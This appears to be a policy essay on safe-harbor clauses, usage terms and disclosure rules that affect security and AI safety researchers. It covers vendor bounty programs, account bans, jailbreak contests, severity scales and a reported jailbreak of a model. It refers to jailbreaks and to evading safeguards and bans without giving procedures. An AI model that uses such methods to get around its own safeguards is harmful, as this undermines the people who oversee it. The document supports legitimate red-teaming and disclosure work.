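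What counts as an accident is less clear when a researcher lets an AI agent do the testing. NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026) warns that automation can seem to conflict with the duty to minimize harm, especially if the tool is largely untested. A vendor could clarify this by stating whether its safe harbor covers mistakes made by a researcher's tools.

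Finally, the airline promises that if a third party takes legal action against a researcher who followed the policy, the airline will make her compliance known. It doesn't promise to pay for her lawyer, but its statement could help her end a dispute early. Pisaniello and colleagues report that one lawyer told the Park and Thomas team that vendors often drop a threat as soon as a lawyer appears for the researcher.

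The clause does not mention defamation or fraud, two of the six legal risks that participants in that study named most often. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler note that computer scientists have paid relatively little attention to fraud, and that many of them believe most of the remaining legal risks are only civil. If the researcher opened her second account under an invented passenger's name, the waiver of usage terms might not settle whether she had committed fraud. The airline could reduce that worry by expressly permitting test accounts with invented details.

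### Strong and weak wordings

A vendor's clause can sound almost the same as the model clause but give researchers much less protection. The wordings in this table are simplified examples.

| Wording | What the researcher gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Research under this policy is authorized" | Permission she can show to a prosecutor or a court | The vendor can authorize tests only on systems it controls |
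| "We will not sue you for research under this policy" | A promise from this vendor | Others may still argue that she had no authorization |
| "We do not intend to sue researchers" | A statement of the vendor's present plans | The vendor may change its mind |
| "We will not sue if, at our discretion, we find that you acted in good faith" | A promise that depends on the vendor's later judgment | She cannot tell beforehand whether she qualifies |
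| "You must comply with all applicable laws" | No protection | Any doubt about the legality of her test counts against her |

A promise not to sue may be enough for someone who has already found a flaw and only wants to report it safely, but a researcher who hasn't started testing needs permission to do so.

Discretion is a problem because the vendor exercises it after the researcher has taken the risk. For example, Anthropic makes the "sole determination" of who has acted in good faith, as described in the first section. Park and Albert think that ambiguous terms may make a safe harbor less useful, although a court might require the company to interpret them in good faith. That helps little if a researcher wants to avoid court altogether. Defined conditions, such as using only her own accounts and stopping when she sees personal data, let her check her own conduct as she works.

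A requirement to obey all laws can be circular, because whether a researcher's test is lawful may depend on whether the vendor authorized it. A vendor that only tells her to obey the law has not said whether the test is authorized. Piao and colleagues found compliance requirements in 36% of the AI vendors' policies that do not mention AI flaws and in 46% of those that do. In the first group, three quarters of the requirements named no particular law. The model clause also tells researchers to comply with applicable laws, but only after the company has declared their work authorized, so the requirement is much less of a problem there.

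### Elazari's criticism of bounty terms

Elazari helped write the model clause because she thought many bounty programs exposed the researchers they invited to legal danger. In *Hacking the Law*, Elazari (2018) used a survey of bounty terms to argue that companies and platforms sometimes shifted the risk of civil and criminal liability onto researchers instead of authorizing their access. Her slides list Twitter, Yahoo, AVG, Google and Netgear among the companies whose terms required researchers to comply with all local and national laws.

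Elazari argues that such terms can leave a researcher worse off than having no contract. Suppose a company invites a researcher to look for ways into its servers and makes her agree to break no law. If a court later decides that the company never authorized her access, she may have violated both the anti-hacking law and her contract. Bounty terms are also standard contracts, which she can accept or refuse but not negotiate. Elazari therefore urged researchers to negotiate as a group.

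The Parallax's *Bug bounties have bugs of their own* reports that Elazari found only four bounty programs whose safe harbor terms matched a US Justice Department framework for disclosure programs. In a later guest post for Bugcrowd, she wrote that around 19 companies had adopted protective language. The two counts may use different standards, so they are poor evidence of how fast the terms improved.

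Her survey examined what companies wrote and provides little evidence of how often they took researchers to court. BSidesSF's *Hacking the Law* (2021), the notice for a repeat of her 2018 talk, mentions one public case of a bug hunter who was allegedly threatened under the CFAA. One case doesn't show that such threats were common in bounty programs, though disputes often stay private. The criticism holds even if lawsuits are rare, because a researcher who reads the terms has to decide whether to report a flaw before knowing how the company will behave.

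Part of the industry responded by changing the terms. Bugcrowd, for example, joined Elazari in launching disclose.io. In her guest post, Elazari argued that clear language also helps companies avoid extortion and damage to their reputations. Some bounty hunters were less concerned. Of those Akgul and colleagues interviewed, four thought hunters were responsible for staying within the law themselves, and one said that legal threats were rare.

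A company's lawyer might also object that a broad authorization would protect a thief who claimed to be doing research. That risk justifies attaching conditions to the authorization, but not leaving it out. The model policy's conditions forbid extortion and limit how much data a researcher may access.

### Whether the promise leads to more reports

The argument that a safe harbor increases reporting has four premises: researchers fear legal action, they read the clause, they believe it, and it covers what they want to do. All four must hold for a particular researcher before the clause can change her decision. If f is the share of researchers whom fear holds back, r the share of those who read the clause, b the share of readers who believe it, and c the share of believers whose work it covers, then the largest share of decisions that the clause could change is

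f × r × b × c

With the invented values f = 0.4, r = 0.5, b = 0.7 and c = 0.6, the result is 0.084. Of every 100 researchers, 40 are afraid, but the clause could win over only about eight. If the vendor widened its coverage so that c rose to 0.9, the clause could win over about 13.

The premise about fear is well supported for at least some researchers. Half of the respondents to Doe and Whittaker's survey had received a legal threat. The interviews by Akgul and colleagues show more directly how a safe harbor affects people's decisions. Sixteen of the 24 bug hunters considered programs without a safe harbor risky, and six would not consider joining such a program. Five did not find a safe harbor essential, and one of them said that local law already gave the same protection.

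The interviewers concentrated on the factors each person cared about most, so these numbers are not estimates for all bug hunters. Elazari also co-wrote the paper, although the hunters' answers are plausible without her influence. A bigger difficulty is that the hunters were describing how they choose programs. Someone who avoids a company without a safe harbor may spend the same hours testing another company's product, so the first company loses reports but the total may stay the same.

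The premise that researchers read the clause is weaker. One interviewee saw no need to check for a safe harbor because all HackerOne programs should include one. Another admitted to sometimes forgetting to read a program's whole scope and then reporting vulnerabilities outside it. That can leave a researcher without legal protection when the safe harbor applies only to research that follows the policy. Two interviewees are too few to show how common these habits are, but experienced hunters evidently do not always read the terms.

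A researcher who trusts a platform may feel safe without reading a program's policy. A platform that requires every program to include a strong safe harbor clause could therefore do more for her confidence than one vendor's careful drafting. But if she wrongly assumes that a program has a safe harbor, she will take a risk she didn't intend.

Whether researchers believe a safe harbor seems to depend on the company's conduct as well as the policy's wording. Four interviewees avoided only programs that had sued hunters before, and eight could recall cases of legal action against hunters. In Park and Albert's experience, organizations with mature security programs are less likely to threaten researchers, because they know that threats discourage later reports. Researchers may therefore trust a good clause because it suggests that the company understands security work. Two of the bug hunters valued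 a safe harbor partly because it acknowledges that they are not criminals.

The company can also withdraw its permission. Some courts have treated a cease-and-desist letter, together with contract terms, as a sign that the recipient no longer had authorization. Park and Albert advise a researcher who receives such a letter to stop and consult a lawyer. A company could make its promise more credible by stating that any change applies only to tests done after it announces the change.

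The last premise, that the clause covers the researcher's work, often fails because there is no clause. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor in 67% of the AI vendors' policies that mention AI flaws (roughly 32 of 48), but in only 18% of those that don't (roughly 22 of 120). Including vendors without any policy, about 54 of the 264 in the sample, or a fifth, offer a safe harbor.

Vendors that mention AI flaws tend to have fuller policies in general, while the other group includes companies that publish little more than an email address. The difference between the two groups therefore doesn't mean that thinking about AI leads vendors to add a safe harbor. The team also recorded only whether a policy had some form of safe harbor, so the 67% could include both a vendor that authorizes research and one that merely "does not intend to sue."

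Even a strong safe harbor clause usually protects only research that follows the policy, and the policy often doesn't cover tests for bias. A vendor can also close a researcher's account without breaking its promise not to sue. Park and Albert consider account closure a more common response to a breach of terms than a lawsuit.

The interviews are therefore good evidence that a safe harbor affects where some bounty hunters choose to work, but much weaker evidence that it increases the total number of reports, particularly from people who have never joined a bounty program.

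### Other companies and public prosecutors

A vendor can waive only its own legal claims. This limit matters for AI products because they often combine several companies' systems. A startup's travel assistant might run on a rented server, use another company's model and connect to an airline's booking system. The startup can authorize tests of its own code, but if a researcher's prompt makes the assistant pull strangers' records from the booking system, the airline may have claims that the startup cannot waive.

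In the formula from the first section, q is the chance that reporting brings legal action and L is the cost to the researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees a 2% chance of action by the startup, 0.5% by the other companies and 0.1% by a prosecutor. Then q is 2.6%, and if L is $20,000, her expected loss is $520. A safe harbor that she trusts might reduce the startup's 2% to 0.1%, which would lower q to 0.7% and her expected loss to $140. A prosecution would cost her far more than most civil disputes, but the example shows why the clause can be valuable even though it binds only one company, if that company is the one most likely to act.

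The researcher could still face a civil suit because the CFAA does not limit lawsuits to the computer's owner. According to Park and Albert, anyone harmed by the access can sue if they can plausibly claim at least $5,000 in harm. Some courts have counted the cost of investigating an intrusion toward that sum, while others have begun to count only technical damage. The startup's promise to confirm that the researcher followed its policy would give her only limited help, since the startup had no right to authorize access to the airline's computers.

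Prosecutors also make their own decisions, though since May 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors that they should decline CFAA cases over good-faith security research. Under the policy's definition, which NextJenSecurity reproduces, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and do so in a way designed to avoid harm. She must also use what she learns mainly to promote the security or safety of that kind of product or its users. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

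This policy protects researchers whether or not the vendor has a safe harbor, but it does not bind the courts, as Park and Albert point out. It also does not stop private lawsuits or, because it is federal, charges under the computer crime laws that most US states have. Its definition refers to security flaws, so someone studying bias or false statements may not be covered. She may not need the protection, however, if she only uses an account the vendor gave her to see information open to any user.

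The policy appears to have remained in place in 2026. NextJenSecurity treats it as current guidance, and *Above the Parapets* recommends it as a model for other law enforcement agencies. But the Justice Department could revise it without a vote in Congress.

### Protection in other countries

A US vendor's safe harbor doesn't control how a foreign court applies its own law. A researcher in one country may test a product from another, on servers in a third, so more than one set of laws may apply. Park and Albert warn that US law can also create legal risk for people abroad if their testing affects computers or people in the United States.

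The European Union has encouraged its member states to protect researchers but has left the details to them. In Recital 75 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, it urges governments to address researchers' possible criminal liability as far as national law allows. A recital explains a law's purpose and doesn't by itself create a defense researchers could use in court.

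NextJenSecurity lists Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal as EU members that legally protect security research within specific limits, and says that others are reviewing their laws. Such protections usually require good faith and mostly apply to criminal cases, so a researcher in one of these countries may still need the vendor's promise not to bring a civil claim. A researcher who relies only on the vendor's policy may miss a condition in the national law.

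The UK government committed in late 2025 to revising the Computer Misuse Act, according to *Above the Parapets*, which still described reform as an open opportunity in 2026. How much a new law would help depends partly on whom it protects. NextJenSecurity argues that legal protection should cover people who find flaws by accident, because they cannot be expected to know the law or the usual practices.

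## When an AI product's usage terms forbid the testing

Most of these legal protections are for people who look for security flaws. For researchers who study what a model will say or do, the obstacle is often the usage terms they accepted when they opened their accounts.

A researcher who wants to know whether an AI assistant would help a scammer impersonate a bank in letters to pensioners has to ask it for such a letter. If the usage terms forbid requests for help with fraud, her first prompt breaks them, whatever the assistant answers. Yet the same company may have a disclosure policy that asks the public to report unsafe behavior.

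Piao and colleagues quote Anthropic as seeking "any reports on model safety concerns" in Claude. But *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney prohibited much of the work that uncovers such concerns, including jailbreaks. In July 2023, prominent AI companies had pledged at the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

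The terms have a legitimate purpose because they let a vendor remove people who are actually committing fraud. They also help explain why the researchers Park and Thomas interviewed named contract law more often than any other risk.

### Why hosted models make the conflict worse

The vendor of a hosted model receives every prompt, so it can notice breaches of its usage terms that a printer maker would probably never see. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI used human reviewers and automated systems to detect misuse of GPT-4, and responded with warnings, suspensions and bans.

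A chatbot's answers are normally visible only to the vendor and the user who asked, whereas anyone can use a search engine without an account and many social media posts are public. A researcher who loses her chatbot account can therefore no longer observe the product or continue any other work that depended on the account.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher sees a 0.1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $20,000 and a 10% chance of a ban that would cost her $3,000 in lost work. Her expected loss is $20 from the lawsuit and $300 from the ban, so a promise not to sue would remove only a sixteenth of the total. Most of this risk comes from the testing, so it mainly affects whether she tests. But reporting can add to the risk by drawing the vendor's attention to prompts it had overlooked.

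Researchers can avoid bans by downloading a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Longpre and colleagues found that outside testing was concentrated on Meta's Llama 2, which people could run on their own machines, and on OpenAI's hosted models. Llama 2 still came with conditions, such as Meta's right to end a user's license if the model's output became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. A flaw in a downloaded model also may not appear in a hosted product, which can have extra filters.

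### Reid Southen and Midjourney

In late 2023 Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on major films, found that the image generator Midjourney could closely reproduce scenes from well-known movies, and he posted examples online. The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus writes that Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day.

Marcus and Southen report in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that Midjourney banned Southen again after he opened a new account and published more results. He created two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, without refunds. Longpre and colleagues report that such bans soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and that Midjourney's blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to start again.

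The findings were useful to customers as well as film studios, because a customer could have infringed a copyright by accident. In two weeks, Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognizable characters from films and games, some in response to prompts that named no film. The single word "screencap", with routine settings, produced images that looked like particular film frames.

Just before Christmas, Midjourney apparently added a rule against trying to violate intellectual property rights, with penalties that included legal action and a permanent ban. The rule could apply to a researcher who tries to produce a copy to show that the model will make one. The terms also warned that if a user deliberately infringed and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

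Most of this story comes from Southen and his co-author, who believe Midjourney wanted to suppress their findings. The company may instead have objected to prompts that asked for copyrighted films, and may have closed the later accounts only because Southen was already banned. Either way, other researchers could see that someone had published a flaw and lost his account. Midjourney had no bounty program or safe harbor at the time, so Southen could not have protected himself by following its rules.

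### Known bans and feared bans

Southen's case is the best documented. Another Midjourney user, Boucher, reports being banned after exposing weak safeguards around nude images, and presumes that press coverage prompted the ban. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research, with the most by Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what led to each suspension or how many there were.

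The paper's evidence of fear among researchers comes from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. Many researchers began testing only after seeing others do it, and then copied their methods. Some had reason to choose milder tests, such as studying text when images would have revealed more. When researchers were unsure what they could safely publish, they might share findings only with close contacts, which could leave the vendor and the public uninformed.

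As the paper acknowledges, these conversations left out people whom the terms had deterred from testing at all. They also do not show how common each reaction was. They do suggest that lax enforcement does not remove the fear, since many researchers were hesitant to test OpenAI's models even though the company often did not enforce its usage policy strictly. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, therefore describe the threat of a ban as implicit. Researchers infer it from the terms and from what has happened to others.

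The paper's closest example of legal action is The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI argued for dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. The Times was OpenAI's opponent in court, so the case is a poor guide to how a vendor would treat a researcher who reports a flaw privately. Still, researchers who read about it learn that a vendor may describe unwelcome prompts as hacking.

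### A legal and a technical safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. They published the proposal in a paper in March 2024, along with an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed. A version of the paper later appeared at a machine learning conference.

The legal safe harbor is close to the model clause in the previous section and differs mainly in what counts as research. It would cover research on any behavior of the system, including output that the usage policy normally prohibits, so the researcher could ask for the fraudulent letter. The company would also give up the right to be the only judge of good faith, which Meta and Anthropic both reserved at the time.

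A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts of researchers who follow the rules. In the proposed wording, the company agrees not to limit research on the grounds that it might go against the company's interests. The company also agrees to set up an access program in which independent reviewers assess applications promptly, to offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts, and to restore accounts it penalized for good-faith work.

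The company promises only to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers, and an appeal takes time. A student who gets her account back after six weeks may have missed the deadline for her paper.

In return, researchers would take on duties familiar from software security. They would test only systems in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt the service or harm its users. The researcher in the example could therefore obtain the letter but not send it to a pensioner to see whether it works.

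Neither promise protects anyone from criminal law. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the purpose, and a company cannot waive the law. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

### Telling researchers from swindlers

Vendors can object that people who misuse models would claim to be researchers. A scammer and a researcher may type the same prompt, and the vendor cannot see what either does with the answer.

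The Daily Dot reported that Midjourney banned a user who, for a series about how AI would "revolutionize the blackmail industry", had made realistic images of politicians cheating on their wives. The images demonstrated that the safeguards were weak, but they were also the kind a blackmailer would want.

Numbers make the problem harder, because researchers are probably a small minority of the people whose prompts look suspicious. Let r be the share of flagged accounts that belong to researchers, t the share of researchers whom a reviewer correctly clears, and f the share of everyone else whom the reviewer clears by mistake. The share of cleared accounts that really belong to researchers is

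r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose a vendor flags 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to researchers and the rest to misusers. A reviewer who clears 90% of the researchers and 2% of the misusers will clear 90 researchers and 198 misusers. Only 31% of the cleared accounts belong to researchers, even though the reviewer judges about 98% of all flagged accounts correctly.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their work in advance, giving their affiliation, their account key, the sensitive topics they plan to test and a timeline. If the vendor then flags the account, it can compare the prompts with the plan. Suppose 80 of the 100 researchers register, along with 99 of the misusers (1%). The same reviewer now clears 72 researchers and about two misusers, but 28 researchers go unprotected, up from 10.

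Vendors could also let universities, nonprofits or the US National AI Research Resource, a program that shares computing resources with researchers, do the vetting. Each institution would approve its own people and be responsible for any misuse traced to its access keys. The University of Michigan has acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. This would make it harder for a company to favor friendly researchers, unless it chose only friendly institutions.

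The legal safe harbor depends on judging conduct after the fact. To claim its protection, a swindler would have to show that he had followed the disclosure rules. He could not, so the law would deter him as much as before. This reasoning works well for lawsuits but is less convincing for account suspensions, because a swindler whose account stays open during a long review can keep producing letters. A vendor might reasonably suspend the account first, provided that it hears appeals quickly.

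All these methods suit academics better than people who find flaws by accident. A teacher who notices that a homework helper marks some pupils unfairly has no research plan to register and no institution to vouch for her tests. Longpre and colleagues call for more study of the trade-off between widening access and preventing misuse.

### What the vendors' texts promise

The paper compared the policies of seven companies. The table shows the results most relevant to safety testing, as of March 2024.

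| Vendor | Protection for safety testing | Appeals process for restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some, for "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", with unclear limits | Yes |
| Anthropic | None; the safe harbor covered security research, at Anthropic's discretion | None found |
| Google | None beyond security research | None found |
| Meta (Llama 2) | None; the safe harbor covered security and privacy flaws, at Meta's discretion | None found |
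| Cohere | Usage policy permitted adversarial attacks, without an explicit legal promise | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

An appeals process is useful, but it does not commit a company to leaving researchers' accounts alone. Midjourney had an appeals process, and Southen still lost every account he opened.

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to safety research in January 2024, after reading an early draft of the proposal. This is direct evidence that researchers' criticism can change a policy's text, but not that more people then tested OpenAI's models or reported what they found.

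Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, addressed the conflict in its usage policy, which stated that "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable". (The API is the connection through which programs use the model.) Testers had to report any prohibited output immediately and use it only to document the attack. Cohere did not explicitly promise not to sue, but a tester who met these conditions had not broken the usage policy, so Cohere had less reason to sue her or close her account. Other vendors could easily copy this approach.

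Stanford HAI still found no major developer with comprehensive protections in February 2025, and later policies have left gaps. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, welcomes good-faith hackers but refers them to the bug bounty page for the rules and does not itself waive any usage terms.

SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty OpenAI announced in March 2026 follows the rules of the company's security bounty, with additions. Among other things, OpenAI invites reports of ways to evade account suspensions and bans. To test one, a researcher may have to get around a restriction that OpenAI placed on her account. OpenAI does not say in the announcement what happens to her account if she does. Researchers who test the links between OpenAI's agents and other companies' tools must also obey those companies' terms of service, which OpenAI cannot waive.

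Anthropic defines good-faith research narrowly. Johnson writes that its disclosure policy describes such research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks in separate contests, but its standing bounty program excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Outside those contests, someone who measures how often Claude gives dangerous advice may therefore not meet the definition, even with good intentions. IBM (2025), which sells AI tools to businesses, likewise defines the research its safe harbor protects as the search for a security flaw.

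Piao and colleagues found that Skyscanner's policy included a sample query for testing the company's AI for bias. A researcher who models a test on that query has good reason to believe Skyscanner wants the test, even if other parts of the policy are vague.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that the platform's customers can adopt. HackerOne already offered one for security research. It had asked the US Justice Department to explain how the department's policy on good-faith research applies to AI, because the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", as the company's legal chief told Johnson.

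The security version protects people who test websites, software and other conventional systems for vulnerabilities. The AI version also covers work such as probing a model's behavior, bypassing its safeguards and looking for unintended output, even if the result is not a security flaw. Adopters make much the same promises as those in the model clause, including limited exemptions from their usage terms, but only for AI systems they own or control.

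HackerOne also addresses two weaknesses of many older clauses. Its guide says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. Once a company turns on the AI safe harbor, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, so a researcher can be more confident that the protection will still apply when she finishes testing.

The framework only partly solves the problem of usage terms. A company that exempts researchers from a term should find it harder to justify banning them for breaking it, but neither the announcement nor the guide expressly promises to keep accounts open. Adopting the framework also does not change a program's scope, so a company could display the badge for AI research while leaving its chatbot off the list of systems that researchers may test.

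It is also unclear which companies have adopted the AI safe harbor. In its announcement, HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer but does not identify any adopters. OpenAI runs its safety bounty on a rival platform, Bugcrowd. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered Johnson's request for comment. HackerOne predicts better testing, but its announcement gives no figures on reports before and after adoption.

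Companies have been slow to adopt HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research. About four years after HackerOne introduced it, pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by the maker of an automated testing tool, found it in 171 of the 590 programs visible to a researcher's account, or 29%. The AI version may well spread more slowly, because companies have to choose it, whereas HackerOne now turns on the security version by default for new programs.

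pwnkit also sorted the programs' rules on automated tools by searching for certain words, which is a rough method. It found that 131 programs banned automation, 198 discouraged or limited it, 259 did not mention it, and only two expressly allowed it. These rules apply to all kinds of products, but they can be a particular problem for AI research. A researcher may need to send the same prompt a hundred times to learn how often an attack works, and she would normally write a script to do it.

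HackerOne treats a program's ban on automation as binding, whatever the quality of the finding. Under its conduct rules, revised in May 2026, it also penalizes misuse of AI tools, such as using them to report flaws that do not exist. According to pwnkit, the penalties are a final warning, then a 12-month suspension, then a permanent ban. A researcher can therefore lose her HackerOne account as well as her account with the vendor.

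### US copyright law and the EU code of practice

Some researchers hoped a change in copyright rules would help. In 2023 a petitioner asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the DMCA's ban on bypassing digital locks, so that researchers could study bias in generative AI. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the office to extend its existing exemption for security research to cover AI safety research.

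The Librarian of Congress refused the AI exemption in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from vendors' terms and control over accounts, not from the ban on bypassing digital locks. An exemption could not have stopped a vendor from closing an account, so the refusal hurt researchers less than it might seem. The office reviews exemptions every three years, so supporters can try again in the round that ends in 2027.

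The European Union has come closer to a technical safe harbor. In its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an account.

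The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The promise applies only to the most capable models, those that could pose what EU law calls systemic risks. It is also among the rules about evaluators the company has given access to, so a student who tests a chatbot from her ordinary account may not be able to rely on the promise.

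## What the policy requires and promises once a flaw is reported

After receiving a report, a vendor usually wants the researcher to keep quiet while it works on a fix, and the researcher wants to know that one is coming. Vendors put publication and response times in separate clauses, but each clause affects the other. Staying silent is a small burden if the vendor answers within days, but a researcher who never gets an answer may never be able to publish.

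### From a request for delay to a non-disclosure agreement

Vendors restrict publication in four main ways. The wordings in this table are simplified examples.

| Rule | Typical wording | When she may publish if the vendor never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Request for delay | "Please give us reasonable time to fix the problem" | When she thinks she has waited a reasonable time |
| Fixed deadline | "Please wait 90 days after reporting" | After 90 days |
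| Vendor consent | "Do not publish until we confirm in writing" | Never, if she wants to stay within the policy |
| Non-disclosure agreement | "All findings are confidential" | Not while the agreement lasts, and the vendor can sue her for breaking it |

A deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, because the flaw will become public whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Under a consent rule, the vendor can delay for as long as it likes.

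The bounty policy that Anthropic published in May 2026 in effect requires researchers to get the company's consent before they disclose a flaw. Anthropic writes that it fully supports their right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the timing. But the policy also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw, to the public or to any third party, until they have Anthropic's written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. Anthropic's promise not to sue applies to research that follows the policy, so a researcher who waits six months and then publishes without confirmation may lose that protection. Adding "or after 90 days, whichever comes first" to the confirmation requirement would solve the problem.

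Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other companies. This matters a great deal when several models share a flaw.

Non-disclosure agreements are normal when a vendor hires someone to test its product, but CERT/CC urges vendors to avoid them with outside researchers because they discourage reports. CERT/CC gives no count of lost reports. It also advises researchers to check any agreement they have signed before telling a third party about a flaw.

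### What invited testers agree to

Vendors tend to impose the strictest secrecy on jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its contest for biological jailbreaks into the ongoing private program mentioned in the first section. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In its call for the earlier contest, OpenAI said the agreement covered all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications.

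That wording also covers failed attempts. If 50 specialists each spent a week trying to bypass the safeguards and all failed, the result would be useful evidence that the safeguards work, but none of them could publish it. A tester who thought OpenAI had wrongly dismissed her finding could not publish the correspondence either.

Anthropic's 2025 contest for universal jailbreaks was also by invitation. Its announcement included no publication terms, and Anthropic said it would send detailed instructions to selected participants, so an academic reading the announcement couldn't tell whether she could write a paper about her results. When the contest ended, Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media and other public forums, and which could therefore no longer be kept secret.

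A researcher who refuses to sign can still test the public version of a model, but she gives up the reward and the permission that come with an invitation. If the usage terms forbid her prompts, she could also lose her account.

### Dangerous findings and vendors who are not warned

There is a good case for keeping some jailbreaks secret. After redeploying its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it made secrecy part of that scale. The company also opened a HackerOne program for reporting such jailbreaks in the model.

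The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Together the four scores give a severity level from 0 to 4, but a zero on the first score makes the level 0 regardless of the others. The score for ease of obtaining is the maximum if the technique is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity level.

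This makes sense as a measure of present danger, but it could encourage researchers to publish flaws. If a vendor repaired the most severe flaws first, a researcher who kept a jailbreak private would wait longer for a fix than one who posted it online. Anthropic does not tie repair times or rewards to the scale, and it can raise a flaw's level at its discretion. A vendor could avoid the problem by setting repair priorities as if every reported technique were about to become public.

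Secrecy is harder to justify when other vendors have the same flaw and don't know about it. Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one general-purpose AI system is often present in similar systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five vendors' models share a jailbreak, and that each month there is a 5% chance that an attacker discovers it independently. If the researcher tells one vendor and signs an agreement that stops her from telling the rest, the chance that an attacker finds the jailbreak within a year is

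1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

Four of the five models would still be vulnerable. If she published the exact prompt, attackers would have it the same day. If she told all five vendors privately and they took three months to block it, the chance of discovery before the fix would be about 14% (1 − 0.95^3), assuming a 5% chance each month. Telling every affected vendor privately is the best of these options, but an agreement that covers all "findings" may forbid it. The vendor could warn the others itself, though OpenAI did not state in its July announcement whether it does.

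If nobody can fix the flaw, a private warning helps less, and publishing the prompt after 90 days would give attackers a working method without making any model safer. The researcher could instead publish which models are affected and how often the attack succeeds but leave out the prompt, much as Rehberger left out the text that triggered the data leak in Claude.

Anthropic has had to loosen confidentiality terms for this kind of reason. In its Project Glasswing, selected companies use the Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in software. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared attackers would target them. In May 2026, Anthropic began telling them that they could share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, within the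 norms of responsible disclosure. These flaws were in other software, not in the model, but the terms had created the same difficulty, since a company that knew of a vulnerability could not freely warn others exposed to a similar one.

A report can also have large consequences if someone shares it with a government. In June 2026, Amazon researchers identified a potential jailbreak in Fable 5. According to Hellard's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the issue with US officials. The government responded with an export control letter, and Anthropic suspended its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that the jailbreak was fairly simple, could be achieved with other models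 and did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the report, thought the government's response was disproportionate to the findings.

Amazon is not a typical outside researcher, and few people who find a jailbreak can get a meeting with officials. But a researcher who believes a flaw threatens the public may want to tell a government before the vendor agrees to this. Anthropic's bounty rules against telling third parties make no exception for such cases, although the rules do not cover jailbreaks.

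### Finding someone who will answer

Many researchers cannot find anywhere to send a report, so they face no publication rule. Piao and colleagues found 96 AI vendors without a reporting channel, though about a quarter of these described their security practices on their websites. Data science and machine learning platforms were the most likely to lack a channel; 68% had none, compared with 8% of model providers. Another ten vendors ran private programs whose scope only invited researchers could see.

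Of the policies that mention AI flaws, 65% included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. These groups contain 48 and 120 vendors respectively, so about 68 vendors made such a commitment, roughly a quarter of the whole sample. Some committed to a fixed period, such as 90 days, while others promised only to reply "as soon as possible", which a researcher can never show that a vendor has broken. As with safe harbors, the difference between the groups may only reflect how much fuller the policies that mention AI flaws are.

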